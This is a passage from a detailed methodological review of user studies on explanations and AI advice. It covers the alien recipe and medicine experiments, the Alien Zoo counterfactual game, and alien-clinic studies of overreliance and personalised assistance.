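The larger study added simulation and counterfactual tasks. Each participant again took part in only one of six experiments, so they saw one story and one kind of complexity but did all three tasks.

| Kind of complexity | Levels | Questions per person | Analysed, recipe | Analysed, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2, 5 or 10 lines; 2 or 5 terms in each output | 18 | 59 | 69 |
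| Cognitive chunks | 1, 3 or 5 chunks; explicit or implicit | 18 | 62 | 55 |
| Repeated terms | each input condition appears 2, 3, 4 or 5 times | 12 | 70 | 52 |

The conference paper gives 15 questions for the third experiment, but four levels and three tasks make 12, the number in the technical report.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each experiment, through Mechanical Turk between July and December 2018. They paid $3 for a session that took 19.42 minutes on average, or about $9.30 an hour. Participants first completed a tutorial and answered three practice questions, one for each task. Those who made a mistake received a second set. The researchers kept only people who got every question in one of the two sets right. They also dropped six people who had spent more than five minutes on a single question, presumably because something had distracted them. This left 367 people,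 41% of those recruited.

The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies, they had asked for quick answers or set a time limit, but people guessed as time ran out, and accuracy dropped sharply. The pilots also showed that writing the rules as paragraphs, or putting the conclusion before the condition, affected both speed and accuracy, so the researchers kept the layout that gave the best accuracy and satisfaction. The response times were therefore measured with a fairly favourable layout, which showed inputs in blue and outputs in orange.

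### What slowed people down

The researchers measured how many seconds participants took to submit correct answers, and subtracted each person's average so that slow readers would not distort the comparison. They then estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added. Asterisks mark effects that were significant after correction.

| Change to the decision set | Recipe (seconds) | Medicine (seconds) |
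|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2* |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 | +2.4* |
| One more cognitive chunk | +5.9* | +6.0* |
| Chunks implicit instead of explicit | −7.9* | −13.0* |
| One more appearance of each input condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. Lage and colleagues conclude that chunks matter most, then size, then repetition. They note that machine learning researchers had worked to reduce overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, and suggest that length and new concepts deserve more attention.

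This ranking partly reflects the design. The researchers made every chunk necessary for finding the answer so that participants would not skip any. Each additional chunk therefore added a reasoning step, while most additional lines were rules that did not apply to the alien, so participants could skim them. If the extra lines had also been necessary steps, they would presumably have had a larger effect.

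The order of the effects also differs between the two studies. Each extra line added about three times as much time in 2018 as in 2019. Over the range tested in the medicine story, eight more lines added 26 seconds and four more chunks added 18, so length mattered more. The 2019 result for repeated terms is too imprecise to contradict the earlier one. Judging by the reported p-value, the true effect in the recipe story could plausibly be anywhere from a saving of 1.5 seconds to an increase of 3.2, which includes the 2.4-second increase found in 2018.

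None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 paper. Lage and colleagues think this is because people told to put accuracy first will take longer over a hard question instead of getting it wrong. Participants probably did take longer, but the result does not rule out that complexity also causes some mistakes. The correction for multiple comparisons covers 66 tests, so an effect is significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0008. In the medicine story, each additional output term lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 13%, with a p-value of 0.011. If that estimate is right, someone who is correct 90% of the time with two terms would be correct about 86% of the time with five.

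Simulation was the fastest task. Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer, although Narayanan and colleagues had chosen it in 2018 as the simplest case. According to Lage and colleagues, verification probably took longer because people first simulate the answer and then compare the recommendation with it. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation and produced more mistakes.

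Two independent verifications would roughly halve the odds of a correct answer compared with one, which would not account for all of those mistakes. In the six experiments, the estimated odds of a correct answer were between a tenth and two-fifths as high for counterfactual questions as for verification questions. Keeping track of the altered observation may be difficult in itself. Some participants may also have misread the question. People had told the researchers informally that they found the counterfactual and verification questions hard to tell apart, so the researchers coloured them differently. In the constructed trial, someone who misreads the question as asking whether the alien would like the rice after the change would answer no, but the correct answer is yes.

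Participants also rated how hard each decision set was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The ratings largely followed the response times. Each additional chunk raised them by about 0.2 points, and counterfactual questions were rated 0.3 to 1 point harder than simulation questions. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might save money by relying on ratings, or by testing only simulation. They also warn that the ratings may follow speed because Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, and may like a question for that reason.

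### Why names for concepts did not help

Participants were faster with implicit chunks. This is surprising because programmers and mathematicians name complicated ideas to avoid spelling them out each time, and Lage and colleagues expected names to help here too.

Explicit chunks take participants longer partly because each one needs an additional line for its definition. The decision sets contained three chunks on average, so at the 2019 rate of about a second per line, the additional lines explain 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 extra seconds. At the 2018 rate, they would explain most of the difference found in that study. Participants also have to find out in one place on the screen that the alien is calm, then look elsewhere for the rules that mention calm. Lage and colleagues suggest that named chunks make the decision set harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant words might remove the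 disadvantage. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) suggests that the result could be due to fluency, meaning how easily people process information.

The invented domain may also have contributed. A familiar chunk such as CIA helps because people already know what it stands for, whereas the definition of "calm" in the alien experiments is arbitrary and useful only twice before it changes with the next alien. What people already know about calmness doesn't help and may even get in the way, since it has little to do with snow or weekends. A doctor reading a rule that mentions sepsis doesn't have to look up the definition, and would probably be slower if the rule listed all the signs instead.

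Lage and colleagues recommend testing whether the result persists when the concept is more familiar or occurs more often. They also cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. Until someone runs the recommended test, telling designers to avoid named concepts would be risky, because the alien experiments measured the effort of learning a name but gave participants little chance to benefit from it.

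### Who passed the practice questions

Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of the people they recruited in 2019 from their results. They explain that many participants were rushing through the experiment to collect their payment. They also note that real users of a decision set would normally receive training, which was not practical on Mechanical Turk, so the researchers selected people who could already handle logical rules. They acknowledge that some of those they excluded might have learned the task with more practice.

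The filter was stricter than the one in 2018, when 75% of participants passed. In that study, participants had to get all of the first three practice questions right, or both of two more. If these were all yes-or-no questions, someone who guessed would pass about a third of the time (1/8 + 7/8 × 1/4). In 2019, each set had three questions, including a simulation question, which has many more possible wrong answers. The change should have kept out more people who were guessing, but it also required some skill at all three tasks.

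An invented domain equalises only what people know about the subject. They still differ in how well they handle "and", "or" and chains of rules. The practice questions selected people who handle these well, so the estimate of 6 seconds per chunk applies to that group. People who failed the practice questions might have needed longer, given up, or made the kinds of mistakes that were rare in the accuracy results. They may also benefit most from simpler explanations. Of the remaining participants, 93% were from the United States or Canada and 61% were under 35.

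Later researchers have faced the same problem. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested explanations of two models on 340 people recruited online. They had already excluded another 300 who failed what they call a straightforward comprehension check.

### How far the two stories agree

The two stories gave similar results. In 21 cases, a factor had a significant effect in at least one story. In 19 of them, the 95% confidence intervals for both stories lay entirely on the same side of zero. In the other two, the interval for one story included zero, so no effect was clearly reversed. This much agreement would be very unlikely if the factors had no real effect in the second story.

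But by the table of results, 13 of the 21 cases are differences between tasks, such as the lower accuracy on counterfactual questions, rather than between explanations. The other eight, which all agree between the stories, are the effects of four properties of the decision sets (lines, output terms, number of chunks, and whether the chunks had names) on response times and ratings. This is good evidence that those four properties matter in both stories, but "19 out of 21" makes the agreement sound broader than it is.

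The text of the 2019 papers and the tables in them disagree about which story showed some of the effects:

| Result | Story named in the text | Story according to the table |
|---|---|---|
| More lines and more output terms significantly slowed people in only one story | Recipe | Medicine |
| The effect of verification on speed and accuracy, in the size experiment, was inconclusive in one story | Medicine | Recipe |
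| Counterfactual questions were not significantly slower than simulation in one of the chunk experiments | Recipe | Medicine |
| People rated implicit chunks as significantly easier in only one story | Recipe | Medicine |

The tables are probably right. Lage and colleagues had published the recipe half separately at a 2018 workshop, and the numbers there match the recipe columns of the later tables. They also wrote there that the ratings did not reproduce the advantage of implicit chunks. The mix-up matters little, because an effect can be significant in one story and not in the other even when the two estimates are almost the same. An additional line added 1.2 seconds in the medicine story and 1.0 in the recipe story, and these figures give no reason to think that the stories differ.

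Since the logic was identical, a large difference between the stories would have pointed to the framing. There was none, which suggests that the framing made little difference, provided that participants felt the medicine story was more serious. None of the three measures recorded whether they did. Participants knew that the patients were imaginary, and their pay did not depend on what happened to the alien. In 2018 their satisfaction ratings were slightly lower in the medicine story, which Narayanan and colleagues thought might be because people felt worse about making mistakes there. If participants saw both stories as the same puzzle with different words, the second story was a useful replication but a weak test of whether the stakes matter.

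The researchers also posted the six experiments one after another instead of assigning people to the stories at random. They argue that this is acceptable because they do not directly compare the experiments and found no significant demographic differences between the participants in the two stories. The procedure is adequate for testing whether complexity slows people within each story, but less suitable for testing whether people are slower or less accurate overall in one of them, because the people available in July may differ from those available in December.

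Lage and colleagues infer from the agreement between the two stories' results that there may be general design principles for explanations. But both stories are invented, and the researchers gave them the same logic. Real subjects differ in structure as well as vocabulary. One may need long chains of conditions, while another may depend on many small influences that add up. The experiments can't show whether such structural differences change which explanations work best.

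Two studies that used real data suggest that it might. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained 500 decision trees to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and another 500 to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They searched the sufficiently accurate trees for those that people could simulate fastest, using the response times from each round to choose the next tree. After ten rounds, the search had arrived at the mushroom tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths, but at the income tree that used the fewest inputs. The kind of simplicity that helped people seemed to depend on the data. This is weak evidence, since the participants were a group of machine learning researchers and the team ran the search with people only once per dataset. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, participants had differed so much that the search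 was not worth its cost. The researchers concluded that such studies should recruit the people who will use the models.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared decision trees with sets of weights, which participants multiply by the inputs, as explanations of models that predict wine quality and mushroom edibility. To limit the influence of prior knowledge, they replaced outputs such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". For mushrooms, participants who could see the decision tree simulated the model correctly 79% of the time, against 66% with the weights. For wine, the weights did better in some conditions. Participants working from memory scored 72% if they had studied the weights and 64% if they had studied the tree. When participants had to find a change that would alter the model's output, they scored 44% with the weights and 27% with the tree. The researchers attribute the difference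 between wine and mushrooms partly to the data, in which the relationships are closer to linear for wine.

As in the alien experiments, participants did worse on counterfactual tasks than on simulation. That result has now appeared with different forms of explanation, real data, and a harder version of the counterfactual task. The ranking of chunks, length and repetition has less support. It comes from alien rules that all have the same logical structure, and it changed somewhat between 2018 and 2019. A designer of explanations for a real clinic or kitchen could reasonably use this ranking as a first guess, but would need to test it there. Lage and colleagues leave real tasks, such as finding a model's errors, to future work.

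## Learning the rules of an invented world: the Alien Zoo

Participants in the alien recipe and medicine experiments could read the rules on the screen and only had to apply them, but players of the Alien Zoo, an online game, have to discover the rules themselves. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer built the game to test whether counterfactual explanations help people learn how a model behaves (*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, 2022).

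An invented domain is especially useful for measuring learning because no participant starts out knowing what the aliens eat. The researchers also wrote the rule that determines whether the aliens thrive, so they can compare participants' final beliefs with a known answer.

### The game

Each participant looks after a pack of aliens called shubs and has to find the diet that makes the pack grow. A meal contains zero to six leaves from each of five plants, which differ only in colour, so there are 16,807 (7⁵) possible meals. The pack starts at 20. After each meal, a model predicts a growth rate, which the game converts into a change of −10 to +10 aliens, though the pack never falls below two. The game ends after 12 meals, and the participants with the largest packs earn a bonus.

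After every second meal, participants see their last two choices and what happened to the pack. The control group sees only this, while the explanation group also sees, for each choice, a different meal that would have had a better result. If a choice was already about as good as possible, they see a message saying so instead.

In Experiment 1, the hidden rule is that growth rises with the number of leaves of plant 2, from one to five, but only if the meal also contains one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. Experiment 2 drops the condition on plant 5. In both experiments, the pattern no longer holds at six leaves of plant 2, so participants can't succeed simply by assuming that more is better.

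The model is a decision tree that learned from data the researchers had generated with the rule. To find a better meal, a program looks for the input *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(*h*(*x′*), *y′*) + *C* · θ(*x′*, *x*)

Here *x* is the participant's meal, *h* is the model, and *y′* is the better result set as the target. The first term is large if the model's prediction for *x′* is far from *y′*. The second term, weighted by *C*, is large if *x′* differs a lot from *x*. The program therefore looks for the smallest change that brings the prediction to *y′*.

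### One meal and its explanation

Suppose a participant in Experiment 2 serves 3, 3, 0, 4 and 2 leaves of plants 1 to 5, and the tree has learned the rule perfectly. The meal contains too much of plant 4, so the pack shrinks. The nearest better meal has two leaves of plant 4 and is otherwise the same, so the screen shows 3, 3, 0, 2 and 2.

The participant might conclude that plant 4 is harmful, that the aliens need exactly two leaves of it, or that they like smaller meals, since the total has dropped from 12 leaves to 10. Nothing yet suggests that plant 2 matters. If the participant serves the suggested meal, the next explanation will probably add a leaf of plant 2.

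In Experiment 1, the same meal also contains too little of plant 5, and the nearest better meal is 3, 3, 0, 2 and 4. This makes the game much harder for the control group, because someone who corrects only one of the two plants sees no improvement. A random meal meets the condition on plant 4 about 29% of the time, but both conditions only 12% of the time. Mistakes also make later feedback less useful. Two of the worst possible meals reduce the pack from 20 to two, and from then on a poor meal and a terrible one look the same, because the pack can't shrink further.

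### What the two experiments found

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 45 people for each experiment through Mechanical Turk in March 2022, accepting only workers with a strong record on the site, and randomly assigned them to the two groups. After they removed people who failed the attention checks or kept giving the same answers, 39 remained in Experiment 1 and 43 in Experiment 2.

In Experiment 1, the control group learned almost nothing, and all 19 members finished with two aliens, the minimum. The explanation group's packs grew, and were significantly larger from the ninth meal onward, by at least 1.7 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Because the control group had failed to learn, the researchers ran Experiment 2 to find out whether people could learn a simpler rule without explanations. Some could, but the explanation group was still ahead from the fifth meal onward, by at least 1.5 standard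 deviations. The difference between the groups' progress had a partial eta squared of 0.15 in Experiment 1 and 0.44 in Experiment 2. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for after the other effects in the analysis are set aside.

The researchers had also expected explanations to make people decide faster. Both groups sped up after the first meal, but their decision times did not differ significantly (partial eta squared 0.10 and 0.06).

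After the game, participants ticked the plants they thought were relevant, then those they thought were irrelevant, and rated the feedback from 1 to 5. Each pair of averages in the table lists the control group first, and asterisks mark significant differences. An effect size *r* of 0.1 is conventionally considered small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The two values marked "about" are calculated from the reported p-values.

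| Measure | Experiment 1 | *r* | Experiment 2 | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants judged correctly, "relevant" question (of 5) | 1.9 and 3.0 | 0.52* | 3.0 and 3.2 | 0.09 |
| Plants judged correctly, "irrelevant" question (of 5) | 2.4 and 3.2 | 0.42* | 2.9 and 2.8 | about 0.03 |
| The feedback helped me | 1.8 and 3.7 | 0.54* | 3.7 and 4.7 | 0.49* |
| I was able to use the feedback | 1.2 and 3.5 | 0.76* | 4.0 and 4.6 | about 0.38* |
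| Most people would quickly learn to use it | 3.6 and 3.4 | 0.07 | 4.0 and 4.4 | 0.26 |

The ratings seem to reflect success in the game as much as the quality of the feedback. Both control groups rated the same kind of feedback, a summary of their own choices. Its average helpfulness rating was 1.8 in Experiment 1, where nobody in the control group succeeded, and 3.7 in Experiment 2, where some did.

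### Learning or copying

These results show that the explanations helped people feed the aliens, but it is less clear how much people learned. Each explanation is a complete meal that is better than the one the participant chose, so the participant can simply serve it next. In the example from Experiment 2, someone who copied every suggestion could correct plant 4 at the third meal, then add a leaf of plant 2 at the fifth and another at the seventh. From then on the pack would grow at close to the maximum rate, even if they had no idea which plants mattered.

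The answers about relevant plants help distinguish learning from copying. In Experiment 1, the explanation group did clearly better on these answers, so its members had learned something about the rule. But someone who ticked nothing would score 2 on the "relevant" question, because leaving the two irrelevant plants unticked counts as correct. The control group's score of 1.9 may therefore reflect blank answers more than mistaken beliefs.

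In Experiment 2, the groups scored about the same, although their packs differed greatly. Kuhl and colleagues warn that the total scores may not show a real difference, since everyone in the explanation group named plant 2 as relevant and only 57% of the control group did. But the explanation group did no better on the other plants, where it averaged 2.2 out of 4 on the "relevant" question, against 2.4 for the control group and 2 for random ticking. People had noticed that the suggestions kept adding plant 2. There is little sign that they understood the condition on plant 4, even though their packs could not have grown unless they met it.

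This comparison is imprecise. The journal version, *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (2023), reports that the sample size was based on a power analysis, a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect. The analysis used earlier data from the game and indicated that just over 40 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect by the eleventh meal. A sample large enough to detect differences in pack size may still be too small for a survey with five tick-boxes.

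An older experiment by Lim and colleagues fits the idea that copying matters. They also used an invented system, with inputs called A, B and C, and found that "what if" explanations gave people no advantage. Kuhl and colleagues attribute the different result to their game, which has a concrete goal and lets people act on feedback at once. But Lim and colleagues also showed all the explanations before the test, so people had nothing to copy while they were being tested. The Alien Zoo could show whether copying explains the difference if the last few meals came without explanations, or if participants had to predict the results of meals they had not seen.

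### Better and worse alternatives

A counterfactual explanation can also describe a change that would have made things worse. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) compared this kind with explanations that describe an improvement, using the rule and model from Experiment 2. They recruited 161 people through Prolific, another site for paid studies, and analysed the game results of 158. One group saw better meals and another saw worse ones. A third group saw one of each after every second meal, and a control group saw only its past choices.

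People who saw only better meals did best. They outperformed the control group, which saw no explanations, from the fourth meal onward. They outperformed people who saw only worse meals from the seventh meal and the mixed group from the eighth. Each of these differences was more than one standard deviation. The mixed group outperformed the control group over the last five meals, but people who saw only worse meals did not differ significantly from the control group.

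The researchers suggest that better alternatives suit people who are trying to improve, a match psychologists call regulatory fit. They also mention that worse alternatives may have made people complacent, or that participants may not have cared enough about the aliens going hungry to feel the regret that might have motivated them.

The explanations also differed in usefulness, regardless of how people felt about them. Participants could copy a better meal, but a worse one only helped if they could infer what to change. Suppose a participant has served 3, 3, 0, 2 and 2. Learning that two leaves of plant 2 would have been worse is a real clue, but the participant still has to infer that four might be better. Often the explanation may not have contained even a clue. About 71% of possible meals contain the wrong amount of plant 4, and if growth is equally poor for all of them, no meal can be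 worse under the rule. Any "worse" meal the program found would then reflect small inaccuracies in the tree. The mixed group's intermediate result is consistent with only better meals helping, since its members received half as many of them.

Copying can't explain all of the results. On the two questions about relevant and irrelevant plants, people who had seen better meals judged 6.6 plants out of 10 correctly, significantly more than the 5.2 for those who had seen worse ones, which is about what random ticking would give. The control group scored 6.7, but the researchers had excluded anyone who answered "I do not know", as many in this group did, so those who remained were probably the best informed. Ratings of the feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, although their packs did.

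### What "plausible" means in an unknown world

The smallest change that alters a model's output may be unrealistic. For example, a bank's model might approve a loan if the applicant were 22 years old with 30 years of work experience. Some programs therefore suggest only plausible changes, for instance by choosing from cases in the training data. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, expected that people would learn more from plausible explanations than from those that give the smallest change.

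The study used an earlier version of the Alien Zoo, in which the pack started with 10 members. The rule was also more lenient: growth rose with plant 2 if the meal contained one or two leaves of plant 4 *or* at least four of plant 5. Of the 100 people recruited, 74 remained after quality checks, 40 who received the closest explanations and 34 who received plausible ones.

Contrary to the prediction, people with the closest explanations had larger packs. The difference was significant only for the last two meals (*d* = 0.69 and 1.10), and the effect on progress over the whole game was small (partial η² = 0.03). The groups did not differ significantly in decision time, in their ratings, or in how well they identified the relevant plants.

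The scoring makes the late difference harder to trust. In this version, the game multiplied the size of the pack by a number between 0 and 2 after each meal, so a pack of 10 that doubled five times would reach 320. A few very successful people could therefore raise their group's average a lot. Kuhl and colleagues later replaced multiplication with addition for this reason. They also say that a larger study needs to confirm the result.

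The researchers distinguish several meanings of "plausible". A plausible alternative may be one that is easy to imagine, one that is likely, one that fits what a person already knows, or one that differs little from what actually happened. A new zookeeper doesn't know which meals are likely and has no prior knowledge to compare them with, so similarity is the only one of these standards they can readily apply. By that standard, the closest meal is the most plausible. The researchers propose this as a reason for the effect, if it is real.

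Participants didn't know what was normal, but even an expert on shubs might have had no reason to prefer a "plausible" meal. The full data set contained every combination of leaves equally often. The researchers trained the tree on a small sample of it, partly to make sure that the two kinds of explanation would differ. If they drew that sample at random, a "plausible" meal just happened to be in the sample and was no more typical of the alien world than any other.

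The experiment therefore compared small changes with larger ones. For the earlier meal of 3, 3, 0, 4 and 2, the closest explanation might be 3, 3, 0, 2 and 2, which changes only plant 4. If that meal isn't in the sample, the program might show 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3 instead. This changes four plants, and the participant can't tell that only the change to plant 4 makes a difference. Unsurprisingly, people learn less from explanations like this.

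The finding supports keeping explanations small when people know nothing about a subject. It is not evidence against plausible explanations in a bank or a hospital, where some combinations are rare or impossible and users often know which. As Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge, every change in the Alien Zoo is feasible and none affects the other plants, whereas a loan applicant can't become younger, and a change in income also affects savings. An invented world could include such restrictions. The experimenter could make some plants grow only together, show participants many ordinary meals until they knew what was normal, and then compare the two kinds of explanation.

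### Explanations from an algorithm and explanations written by hand

The alien recipe researchers wrote their rules by hand. Kuhl and colleagues call this a Wizard of Oz design, because a person plays the part of the machine. They concede that it gives the experimenter more control, for instance to show everyone the same explanation. But it doesn't show how the algorithms that would produce explanations in practice can fail. An algorithm may suggest a pointless change, or give advice after one meal that seems to contradict its advice after another.

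The Alien Zoo uses a real algorithm, so failures of this kind can lower the score, as they should if the aim is to test how useful the method is. The disadvantage is that each participant's explanations depend on the meals they chose, so two people in the same group may see quite different ones. If someone does badly, the reason could be the form of explanation, the search program, a mistake in the tree or an unlucky start, which has lasting effects because the pack size carries over from meal to meal.

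The researchers limited the depth of the trees, because a deeper tree might pick up accidental patterns and lead the program to recommend changes to irrelevant plants. They also checked that the program made no suggestion for the perfect meal. The explanations were therefore probably better than those from a model that nobody could check against a known rule.

In the survey, people reported whether they had noticed inconsistencies in the feedback. In Experiment 1, the average response was 3.0 with explanations and 2.3 without, which was not a significant difference. Some members of the control group reported inconsistencies even though they had seen only an accurate record of their own choices, so the question is a poor measure of how often explanations conflicted. A better check would be to use the models and data that Kuhl and colleagues have published to count the suggestions that changed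 a plant irrelevant to the hidden rule, then test whether people who received more of them learned less.

Using real algorithms also lets researchers compare one with another. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) compared two, UFCE and DiCE, in an adapted game called the Alien Nutri-Solver. The participant feeds a single shub, and its health either improves or doesn't. Participants in the explanation groups could set limits on the number of leaves and press a help button for suggestions, while a control group had no help button. UFCE looks for the nearest workable change within those limits, altering up to three plants. DiCE balances closeness against variety among its suggestions.

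Of 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment, with 24 in the control group and 46 receiving explanations from either UFCE or DiCE. Suffian and colleagues report that UFCE improved performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust, and that people relied on its suggestions significantly more than on those from DiCE. The comparison between the two algorithms rests on small groups, however. Greater reliance is also ambiguous, because people may copy a suggestion without understanding it.

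The adapted game also has two possible standards for a right answer: the written rule and the model that classifies the meals. Under the rule, a healthy meal needs at least three leaves each of plants 2, 4 and 5. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so extra leaves of one plant can make up for too few of another. It was right 97% of the time, but a participant who discovered such a substitution would be right about the model but wrong about the rule. In the original game, the trees accounted for about 89% of the variation in growth in the test data, so that game also used a slightly different standard for meals from the one the researchers used to score the survey.

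## Treating invented patients with a machine's advice

Players of the Alien Zoo received suggestions that nearly always pointed to a better meal. A doctor who uses a decision aid also has to deal with bad suggestions. Later experiments therefore turned the alien medicine questions into a clinic, where participants chose the treatment themselves and the advice was sometimes wrong.

With real patients, the difficulty of a case would depend on what each participant knew about the disease. In the alien clinic, the experimenter can make a case harder for everyone by adding steps, and can randomize when the advice is wrong.

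### The prescription task

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to act as doctors on a medical shift. Each alien has a list of symptoms and its own decision set, and the participant prescribes one of five medicines. In one published example, the alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Four of its eight rules matter:

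- seizures or shortness of breath or brain fog or confusion → low blood pressure
- migraine and thirsty and bloating and low blood pressure → tranquilizers
- shortness of breath or seizures or brain fog or neck pain → broken bones
- (broken bones or seizures) and thirsty and (vomiting or aching joints) → vitamins

Brain fog gives the alien low blood pressure, so tranquilizers are a correct treatment. It also gives the alien broken bones, so vitamins are correct too. Tranquilizers are better because they address four of the observed symptoms and vitamins only three. The best medicine scores 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

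In a red box on the screen, the AI recommends tranquilizers because the alien has low blood pressure. This explanation gives the cognitive chunk that leads to the medicine, so a participant can check the advice by reading two rules. If the AI recommended vitamins because of the broken bones, that advice would pass the same check, and a participant who stopped there would miss the better medicine. The researchers included second-best medicines because people can easily accept them without looking further.

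The advice was chosen at random rather than produced by a real model. For each alien, the recommendation had a 60% chance of being the best medicine, 20% of being the second-best and 20% of being wrong, for an average score of 0.70. The first two recommendations were always the best, so that an early mistake would not put people off. Half of the aliens were hard cases that needed more reasoning but looked much like the easy ones. As described, the advice was equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard cases. This separates the effects of difficulty and bad advice, but a real model probably makes more mistakes on cases that people also find hard.

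### Accuracy, time and overreliance

Some participants received no advice, some saw it with the question, and some saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random for each alien. When participants were under time pressure, the screen showed a countdown for the whole shift and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed.

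In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. They kept up their pace after a timer disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, with or without timers. Another 75 people had failed the practice questions, and the researchers removed 12 for answering too fast or pausing too long.

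The table shows the averages from the second experiment. Overreliance is the proportion of second-best or wrong recommendations on which the participant gave the same answer as the AI.

| Advice | Score, no timer | Seconds | Overreliance | Score, timer | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the question | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
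| After a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without a timer, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With a timer, people who saw the advice immediately were significantly faster and overrelied on it significantly more than the other two groups, but scored similarly. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice immediately offers the best balance of accuracy and time when people are in a hurry.

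Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points while the score fell by only 0.03, because only 40% of the recommendations were less than the best and a second-best medicine still earned half a point. The rise therefore affected about 7% of the aliens, and if it was the same for second-best and wrong medicines, it could have lowered the score by at most about 0.05. The conclusion depends on how often the experimenter made the advice wrong and how many points a mistake lost. In a clinic where bad advice was more common, or where one wrong drug could kill, the same increase in overreliance might outweigh the 14 seconds saved.

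People also differed consistently in how much they overrelied on the machine's advice. The researchers divided participants into a half that overrelied more and a half that overrelied less. A participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. Differences in medical knowledge can't explain this, but differences in effort, skill with logical rules or trust in machines could.

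The half of participants who overrelied less scored higher than both the advice alone and people without advice. This is partly built into the comparison, since anyone who rejects bad advice avoids its mistakes. To address this, the researchers also classified people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten, and the result largely held. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% on hard cases when they saw the advice at once and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way.

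### Agreement is not always reliance

This measure of overreliance counts every agreement with poor advice, including agreement by coincidence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a person changes a correct first answer to match wrong advice, and treats reliance as unknown when the first answer already agrees with the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also counts switches to the AI's answer. The alien clinic could use such a measure only when people answer before seeing the advice.

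In their later study, the researchers argue that coincidence matters little because an alien has many possible wrong answers, and people are unlikely to pick the same one as the AI. This argument is reasonable for wrong medicines, but an alien has at most one second-best medicine. Someone who works through the rules and stops at the first treatment that fits could easily choose it without advice. To measure how often this happens, the experimenter could draw a recommendation for each alien shown to the group without advice, keep it hidden, and count how often participants' choices match it.

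A low overreliance rate isn't necessarily good either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs overreliance with underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. Someone who ignores the red box will rarely overrely, but also gain nothing from the 60% of recommendations that are the best available.

The rates may also be unusual. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites earlier research that people give machine suggestions more weight when a task is unfamiliar, as treating aliens is for every participant. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites studies that link stronger overreliance to harder tasks. On the other hand, the screen contains everything a participant needs to check the advice, which is rarely true in a hospital. Swaroop and colleagues add that new puzzles may keep people thinking carefully, so making them answer before they see the advice may change less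 than it would in routine work. A rate of 41% among invented patients is therefore a poor forecast of the rate among real ones. Comparisons between forms of advice are safer to generalize, though they can also shift, as the example of answering first shows.

### Adapting the advice to the person

If people differ consistently in how much they overrely, an assistant could treat them differently. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, using the same clinic and timers for everyone. To identify overreliers quickly, they inserted probe questions with deliberately wrong advice.

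In the first experiment, with 147 people, answers to two probes identified overreliers with 92% accuracy. But the researchers defined overreliers by their behaviour on all questions in the first ten minutes, apparently including the probes. Judging by the reported timings, a typical participant saw only about six poor recommendations in that period, and two of those were the probes. Some of the 92% accuracy therefore probably comes from using the same answers both to define overreliers and to identify them. A test on later questions alone would show how well the probes predict behaviour.

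The second experiment had 526 participants. The personalised policy began after two probes, about six minutes into the shift. It showed overreliers advice at once when the AI was certain and no advice when the AI was uncertain. Other participants saw advice at once except on easy cases where the AI was certain, which they answered first. The researchers compared this policy with three others: a swapped policy that gave each group the other's treatment, advice at once on every question, and a random mix. Scores in the table are relative to the advice's own score.

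| Policy | Overreliers: score | Seconds | Others: score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 |
| Swapped | −0.03 | 37.5 | +0.08 | 39.8 |
| Always at once | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 |
| Random | −0.10 | 39.1 | +0.09 | 48.6 |

Overreliers scored significantly higher with the personalised policy than with any other policy. The remaining participants' scores did not differ significantly between policies, but the personalised policy made them slower than the swapped policy or constant advice did. Across all participants, the personalised policy did not significantly improve accuracy.

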